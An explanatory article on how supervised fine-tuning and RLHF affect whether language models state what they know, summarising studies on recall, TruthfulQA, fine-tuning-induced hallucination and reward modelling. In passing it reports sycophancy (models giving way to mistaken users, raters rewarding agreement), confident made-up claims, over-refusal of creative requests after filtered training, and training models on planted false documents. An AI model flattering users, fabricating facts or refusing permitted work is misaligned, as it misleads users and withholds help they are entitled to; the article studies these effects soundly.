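# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they shape what language models say, and whether models then say what they know

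## What does a language model know before fine-tuning?

Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model, a neural network that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions. In SFT, they train the model to reproduce example answers. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined SFT and RLHF in the sequence that has since become standard, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred these models' answers to the original model's, but that doesn't establish whether a model trained this way states what it knows when something favors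 a different answer.

RLHF began with games and simulated robots, not language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A network learned a reward from these choices and the program learned to maximise it, although people had rated less than 1% of its interactions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a text. They used 60,000 for summaries, but the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning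 to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their raters more closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, widened the aim from single tasks to a general assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and Ouyang's team adopted that wording.

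### Predicting the next token

SFT and RLHF both start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token in a text. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually followed a higher probability. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. Askell and colleagues' largest model had 52 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books.

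The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and an answer y that consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A language model can be seen as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities.

Facts get into the weights because they help with prediction, although the formula has no term for truth. A network that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" predicts web text better than one that does not. A model's stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, consists of the facts it can recall from its weights without finding them in the prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes this knowledge from contextual memory (the text in the prompt) and external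 memory.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to just before the fact and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question added at the end. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of the gradable attempts at either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where the band Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). A fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four.

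GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without intermediate reasoning, and 11 to 12% with it. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. It recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6% for popular ones. Both models had been tuned, so these figures do not isolate what the base models had stored, although completing a passage is about as close to the original training task as an outsider can get. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because its facts are relatively prominent.

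Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at the network's internal activity instead. They paired correct answers with plausible wrong answers to the same question, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from internal activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three small tuned models, the classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% more for Llama 3 to 57% more for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

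The significance of this is uncertain, because a trained classifier may pick up signals that the model doesn't use when it writes an answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler interpretation, that the model stores such facts but produces them only in contexts similar to those in which it encountered them. Under either interpretation, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

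### The likely falsehood

A base model may not state a fact it has stored because its recall is weak, but also because it is trained to predict text. It treats a question as text to continue, and the likely continuation may be an answer, a second question (as on a quiz sheet), or a badly informed forum user's reply. Stiennon and colleagues point out that training for likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the less apt of two synonyms. It also trains the model to assign probability to poor human text as well as good text.

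When many people repeat the same mistake, the mistake can be the likely continuation of a text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting false answer an imitative falsehood and contrasts it with ordinary error. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, made an ordinary error when it gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123. The correct product is 152,643, and a better predictor of text should get closer to it. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced an imitative falsehood when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. It answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version, with 350 million weights, replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The larger model had learned more of what people write, including their superstitions.

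Lin, Hilton and Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark to measure this. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A separate score records whether the answer is informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 21%. A person with internet access reached 94% and 87%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family.

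Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the results might have reflected only quirks of GPT-3, such as trouble with odd syntax. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make plain trivia questions of the same form, and larger models did better on these. On the original questions, truthfulness also fell with size in the GPT-Neo/J family, which had not been used to select them. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Imitation is therefore the more likely explanation, although subtler weaknesses in handling meaning, rather than form, remain possible.

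The decline in TruthfulQA scores with model size did not last. By 2025, the highest scorers in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) were often the most capable models overall. That paper replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice version with a choice between two answers, because a model could score by picking the odd one out. The two-answer version can also be partly solved without reading the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, and it sorted true from false with 68.9% accuracy. This is partly because the correct reply to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no". A high score today is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. The benchmark was more useful in 2022, when InstructGPT gave truthful and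 informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

### Belief, accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

TruthfulQA scores only a model's statements, so it cannot show whether GPT-3 had stored the facts about mirrors and produced the superstition anyway. Telling these cases apart requires a working definition of a model's *belief*, which here means the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition to test whether models contradict themselves under pressure. The definition implies nothing about consciousness. *Accuracy* is then agreement between belief and the facts, *truthfulness* is agreement between statement and the facts, and *honesty* is agreement between statement and belief. *Truthful AI* (2021) expresses the last two as conditions, so that a system is truthful if it states only what is true and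 honest if it states only what it believes.

The capital of Australia, which is Canberra, shows how they separate.

| Belief | Statement | Accurate | Honest | Truthful | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes | yes | The model recalls the fact and states it |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | no | no | The model gives way to a mistaken user |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes | no | The model has learned a common error |
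| Sydney | Canberra | no | no | yes | The model repeats a correct passage in the prompt |

Each property can hold alone, but for a direct answer to a question with one right answer, any two imply the third. The table doesn't cover abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Abstaining asserts nothing false about Australia, and TruthfulQA counts it as truthful even if the model could have given the right answer. But "I don't know" may still be a false statement about the model itself.

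Belief is also narrower than stored knowledge. A model that completes the passage about Oasis correctly but answers the bare question differently each time has stored the fact but has no belief about it. Even consistent answers to neutral questions may not carry over to other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. On direct questions, the models chose the planted falsehood 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the planted choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

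Researchers disagree about whether to require truthfulness or honesty. *Truthful AI* favours truthfulness, because outsiders can check a statement against the world but can't reliably read a network's beliefs. A developer could also satisfy an honesty rule by building a system with convenient false beliefs. Ren and colleagues object that supposed tests of honesty mostly measure accuracy, so a model that merely knows more looks more honest. The "honest" in "helpful, honest, and harmless" covers both ideas. Askell and colleagues ask that the assistant give accurate information, be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and be open about the limits of its knowledge.

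### Four conflicts

Take a model whose belief about Australia is accurate. Its statement can still go wrong under four kinds of pressure.

- **Text in the prompt.** A web page pasted into the prompt gives the capital as Sydney, and the answer can follow the page or the weights.
- **The user's opinion.** The user is sure that it is Sydney. Fitting the answer to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.
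- **What raters reward.** The people who compared answers during training may have preferred a confident or agreeable answer to a correct one, much as the raters of Ziegler and colleagues may have favoured copying. Nothing in the prompt reveals this pressure, because it acted earlier.
- **An instruction to say something false.** The company that runs the assistant tells it to inform every customer that the capital is Sydney.

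A model should not always answer from its stored knowledge. A page in the prompt may be newer than the training data, a user who contradicts the model may be right, and a novelist may want a character who gets a country's capital wrong.

An invented case puts numbers on the conflict with a user's opinion. A user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it is surely Sydney. Without that remark the model consistently answers Canberra. With it, the model after SFT says Canberra with probability 0.7 and Sydney with probability 0.3:

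π(Canberra | x) = 0.7 and π(Sydney | x) = 0.3,

where π is the policy and x is the user's message, remark included. If the system always output the likeliest answer, every such user would read "Canberra". If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, about 300 of every 1,000 such users will read that the capital is Sydney, from a model that answers correctly when nobody suggests otherwise.

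## How does supervised fine-tuning work, and when does it teach guessing?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes an answer by far the most likely continuation of a question. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on a small collection of prompts, each paired with an answer that someone wrote for this training.

### From demonstrations to new weights

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, using at most 200 from any one customer. People rarely sent plain GPT-3 the kind of instructions needed to train the first version, so contractors invented tasks. The contractors, about 40 people who had passed a screening test, also wrote the example answers, or demonstrations. They had to work out what the customer wanted, skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and keep in mind that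 the answer should be true. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

During training, the network reads a prompt x followed by its demonstration y and outputs a probability for each token of the demonstration, given everything before it. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

L(θ) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where θ stands for the weights and π for the policy they define. This is the penalty from the base model's training, added up over the answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, because they want the model to write answers and not users' questions.

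Suppose the demonstration is "It is Canberra." and the model gives its four tokens ("It", "is", "Canberra" and the full stop) probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The penalties are 1.61, 0.11, 0.51 and 0.22, for a total of 2.45. The penalty for "It" is the largest because the model could still have started another question at that point. That penalty is about three times the one for "Canberra", which reflects the model's uncertainty about the city.

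An algorithm then calculates the gradient ∇L, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and in practice each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples. The network computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes the score of "Canberra" up in proportion to the probability it still lacks, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.3, the gradient would push its score down three-quarters as strongly as it pushes the score of "Canberra" up.

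Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the training set. After the first epoch, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training answers at the expense of new ones, and many developers would stop there. But people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further epochs, as did the scores from the reward model, the network that predicts human preferences. The team used the reward model's scores to choose the final version. The measures probably diverged because the held-out loss depends on the probability the model gives to one contractor's exact wording, while raters judge whatever the model writes.

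The content of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. The team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters liked these models' answers slightly less than those of the model trained on the contractors' 13,000 prompts. Public collections focus on classification and question answering, which a program can score. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

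### What imitation can and cannot teach

A demonstration shows the model a good answer but doesn't identify bad ones. In the example above, training makes "Sydney" less likely only because the contractor didn't write it. It makes "called" less likely for the same reason, although "It is called Canberra" would have been just as good. Stiennon and colleagues described this weakness in likelihood training generally, and better training text doesn't remove it.

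Another problem is that the contractor's knowledge differs from the model's. The contractor answers from memory or looks the matter up, but the model receives only the finished text. If the contractor writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has stored, training pushes the model to withhold it. Demonstrations that state facts the model lacks push it to make claims without a basis. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a widely used set of demonstrations, in which an answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model is unlikely to have seen that reference often enough to recall it, but it can easily learn from the example that a good answer puts a surname and a year after a scientific claim.

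In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and obtained a competitive assistant, LIMA. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning teaches it only which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If the hypothesis held strictly, SFT would change how answers are presented but have little effect on whether they are true.

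Some later evidence supports it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to comparisons of models before and after SFT in which mainly the probabilities of stylistic tokens had shifted. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a chosen score δ when it has access to those weights:

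C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }.

The program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of additional weights. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a base model is available. Without such a program, the base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the open model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. No one can compute the shortest possible program, so 4,358 bits is an upper limit on the length needed to reach that score.

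The critics' evidence comes from training on more data. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that format and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score, because a short program can achieve most of it, while the last few points may take far more information.

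The short programs were mostly for mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their success is weak evidence about factual recall. A change that takes little information to specify can also make a model much less truthful. For example, the instruction "always give a specific answer" is only 29 characters long.

### Facts the base model lacks

Researchers had suspected that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge teach it to make things up. Leo Gao argued along these lines in a 2021 post, as did John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a 2023 talk. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

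They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they gave it each question in ten prompts, each starting with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

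| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | not needed |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | not needed |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right |
| Unknown | never right | never right |

By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown to the model. The team then fine-tuned it on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were not in any of those sets. The model had to answer from what it had stored before fine-tuning.

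It learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. With an even mix of the two, it did best after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and it answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly. After 50 epochs it could reproduce every training answer, but its test score had dropped to 38.8%. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference at the earlier point and a large one at the end. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the scores well:

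correct answers (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example therefore hurt slightly more than learning a known one helped.

The damage extended to facts that the base model had recalled reliably. When the team trained only on unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. InstructGPT was trained for 16 epochs, which is between the two stopping points, although the data differ too much for a direct comparison. A developer who stops when ratings peak, as Ouyang's team did, may have no way of noticing that the model has begun to learn unfamiliar facts.

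These results also count against a strict reading of the format hypothesis. Every training set had the same question-and-answer format, yet the choice of facts changed how well the model used its stored knowledge. It answered 69.9% of the maybe known test questions correctly after training on maybe known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Its score on highly known questions was nearly the same either way. However, the experiments used one model and very short answers.

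### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined what a model writes when it has no stored fact to draw on. On a familiar question, training can lower the loss by strengthening a link between question and answer that the base model already has. On an unfamiliar one there is no such link. Training can still lower the loss by making the model's answers match the overall mix of answers that unfamiliar questions receive. The authors call this the "blind guess". It is the distribution P that minimises

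Σ −log P(yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and yᵢ is the answer in each. The minimum lies where P equals the frequencies of those answers. If half of them are B and half are C, the best blind guess is B or C with equal probability, whatever the question.

The team created this case by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small base model from Meta, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with the options A to D. The answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. The less familiar the subject, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C. Another copy, trained on unfamiliar examples that used all four letters equally, approached an even split between all four instead.

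In an experiment on trivia questions with written answers, a model trained with the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. When they scattered the same number of "I don't know" answers across the training set regardless of familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model must therefore have learned from the training set which kind of answer to give to unfamiliar questions.

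Ordinary demonstrations give specific and confident answers, because people tend to write about what they know or have looked up. After ordinary SFT on biographies, 47% of the facts in the biographies the model wrote were true. Its answers about obscure subjects contained about as much detail as those about famous ones, but more of that detail was false. The model described *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, as the story of a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy.

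### Guessing or forgetting?

Kang and colleagues studied models' answers to questions they could never have answered, while Gekhman and colleagues studied errors on facts a model once knew. Gekhman and colleagues took these errors as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis. But the errors could also occur because learning new facts damages the model's memory of similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

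They first reproduced the damage in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by training it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its score on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

Next they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After learning a million places with name-like labels, it scored 39 points lower on real facts it had known. With random codes, the drop was never more than 4 points, however many places it was taught. With 10,000 places, the drop grew as the labels became more like real names, from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of hybrid and 10.3 for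 the most name-like labels.

All of these facts were new, so training on them should have produced a general habit of guessing whichever labels the team used. That makes interference between similar facts the better explanation for most of the errors on known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a related finding, that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues' figures also fit this explanation fairly well. On kinds of question absent from the training set, the harm from unknown facts was 3.0 in the formula above instead of 8.3. However, interference between similar names does not obviously explain why there was any harm on those questions.

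The experiment with invented places doesn't rule out blind guessing, because Kang and colleagues observed it only on unfamiliar questions, and this experiment tested only familiar ones. SFT can probably both damage some facts the model had learned and encourage it to make up answers where it had learned none.

To reduce interference, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training on the full set with an added penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the copy's. With the penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost about 2 points on old ones instead of 15. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of demonstrations, the loss was 1.7 points instead of 7.4. The penalty helps the model retain facts it already has, but doesn't specifically train it to hold back on those it lacks.

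### More truth or more detail

A developer can also remove unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues split each demonstration into single claims and estimated the base model's certainty about each from the probability it gave to alternative words that would contradict the claim. They deleted the least certain quarter of the claims and had a language model rewrite the rest as fluent text. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B for three epochs on different mixtures of LIMA and LFRQA, a collection of long, human-written answers on subjects such as finance and biomedicine.

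The truthfulness score is the share of claims that are true in biographies and in descriptions of other subjects. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model fine-tuned on LIMA, and was told to ignore whether the answers were true. The informativeness score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model won plus half the percentage it tied.

Truthfulness rose on both tests for every combination of model and training data. With Llama and all of LFRQA, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50% to 71%, while informativeness fell from 15.6 to 10.0. Adding LIMA's richer demonstrations to the unfiltered data raised informativeness to 26.3 but lowered the share of true claims to 47%.

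The trade-off was much weaker for the larger Qwen model. In seven of eight comparisons on the descriptions, removing uncertain claims made its answers both more informative and more truthful. This is likely because fewer of the demonstrations are unfamiliar to a model with more stored knowledge. Early stopping prevented most of the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with short answers, but it looks less promising here, since three epochs of training on long answers were enough to do damage.

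### Training only on what the model can recall

The probability a model gives to a claim depends on the claim's wording and position, so it is an unreliable sign of what the model knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly in *Stick to What You Know*. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5 mini as a helper model to prepare the demonstrations in four steps.

1. The helper splits a demonstration into claims and picks out those that require stored knowledge.
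2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions draw an answer that supports it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
4. The helper rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

The team spent $44 applying this method to 3,467 demonstrations that volunteers had written for a project called Open Assistant. For the base model Qwen 3 4B, the method removed 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 demonstrations into refusals.

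One demonstration states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined. The method deleted the claim, although it is true. This serves honesty more than accuracy, because the model keeps its mistaken belief but is no longer trained to contradict it.

The team then had the fine-tuned models write biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They compared Recall Rewrite with Wu and colleagues' filter and with FLAME, a 2024 method that replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own.

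| Training answers | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Base model's own answers (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Uncertain claims removed (Wu and colleagues) | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did not help, presumably because a base model's own answers also contain made-up claims. Wu and colleagues' filter raised the share of claims that were supported, with almost no loss of supported claims. Recall Rewrite raised that share further, but the model refused to write half the biographies. Judging by the percentages, it made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with about 9,000 after ordinary SFT, and 2,500 fewer supported claims.

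The trade-off was less favourable on a more varied set of 500 subjects, which the model knew more about. The share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the model made about 1,900 fewer supported claims and only about 1,300 fewer unsupported ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false claim is than a missing one.

Most of the refusals were justified. The new model refused to write biographies of 252 people. The model trained with ordinary SFT had produced answers for 248 of them, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who competed in the Eurovision Song Contest. But the new model also refused to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, even though the ordinary SFT model's answer had contained 21 claims about it, all correct.

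Becker and colleagues then tested whether the known claims themselves made the difference by varying their share while keeping the prompts and the 302 refusals the same. When all the knowledge-dependent claims in the demonstrations were unknown to the model, 39.1% of the claims in its biographies had support and it refused 4 times. When half were known, 39.5% had support and it refused 13 times. When all were known, 51.8% had support and it refused 214 times. Removing only half of the unknown claims therefore had almost no effect. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests a reason. If some demonstrations confidently state unfamiliar facts, refusal isn't the usual response to unfamiliarity, so the model doesn't adopt it as its default. Becker and colleagues did not control for length, and the demonstrations with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter.

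Average performance on four general tests, including programming and mathematics, fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. Some of that loss came from faults in the rewriting. The helper had replaced several harmless demonstrations with refusals, including a logic puzzle about pizzas, even though it had removed no claims from it. The fine-tuned model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

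Recall Rewrite makes a model guess less often, but does not make the remaining guesses any better. In its description of Glaceon, a Pokémon character, a model trained this way made 15 false claims, including that the creature has wings. The same base model made four after ordinary SFT.

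## How are human judgements turned into a reward?

Comparisons include examples of worse answers, which demonstrations lack. In the second stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, then trained the reward model to reproduce the rankings by giving each answer a single score. The reinforcement learning that follows favours true answers only to the extent that the reward model scores them higher.

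### From rankings to scores

The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt they sampled between four and nine answers, mostly from models trained only with SFT. A contractor graded each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked all the answers, with ties for those of similar quality.

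The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so Ouyang's team fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

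To build the reward model, they took a language model after SFT, removed the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, and trained the network to output one number instead. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss for one prompt is the average penalty over all its pairs:

L(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

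θ stands for the reward model's weights, w for the answer the contractor ranked higher in a pair, and l for the one ranked lower. The formula is the same logarithmic penalty as in SFT, applied to a prediction of the contractor's choice instead of the next token. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below. In the second case, training moves the two scores toward the contractor's order.

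At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the network overfitted within a single pass because the same answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this and took less computation, since the network had to read each answer only once. The team used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the language model with 175 billion, because training a reward model that size could be unstable.

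### How closely the scores match the raters

The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, most comparisons in the training data were each judged by only one contractor.

To test the reward model, the team divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested it on those of the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors it had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the others. The small drop suggests that it had learned preferences the contractors shared. However, the contractors were few, were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and all worked from OpenAI's instructions.

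The contractors' disagreements also limit how accurate any reward model can be. If they judge independently, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single contractor between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% if they were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair divided them in the same proportion. An accuracy of 72% may therefore be close to the best possible. But accuracy here means agreement with the contractors, so if they all shared a misconception, a reward model that had learned it would be scored as correct on the comparisons it affected.

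### Where truth enters and where it drops out

Whether an answer is true can affect its reward through the contractors' instructions and knowledge. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told them that being truthful and harmless was, in most tasks, more important than being helpful. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful if little was at stake. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer had to reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

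When labelling the training data, though, the contractors had put helpfulness first. The reward model therefore learned from a different order of priorities than the one the team used to judge the finished language model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that putting truth and harmlessness first in training would probably mean teaching the model to refuse some requests, and that it might then refuse too many.

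Better instructions would have solved only part of the problem, because raters can reward only truths they recognise. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked, but a contractor with a misconception would see no reason to skip. The reward model had a similar limit, because with 6 billion weights it had probably stored fewer facts than the largest model whose answers it scored.

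Raters cannot reward honesty directly, because it depends on what the model believes and raters see only its text. They can reward signs of honesty, such as expressions of doubt. OpenAI asked its contractors to favour humility about what is known, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

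The Canberra example shows what happens to a factual disagreement among raters. One answer agrees with the user that the capital is Sydney, and the other says Canberra. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The figure is invented, though raters do sometimes favour agreement over accuracy. If d is the score of the agreeing answer minus the score of the correct one, the average loss on this comparison is

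−0.62 log σ(d) − 0.38 log σ(−d).

It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.62, which gives

d = log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5.

The reward model learns to score the false answer half a point higher. Hiring a thousand more raters with the same tendencies would only make the estimate of d more precise. The score also doesn't record why people chose as they did. Two true answers could produce the same gap if one were better written.

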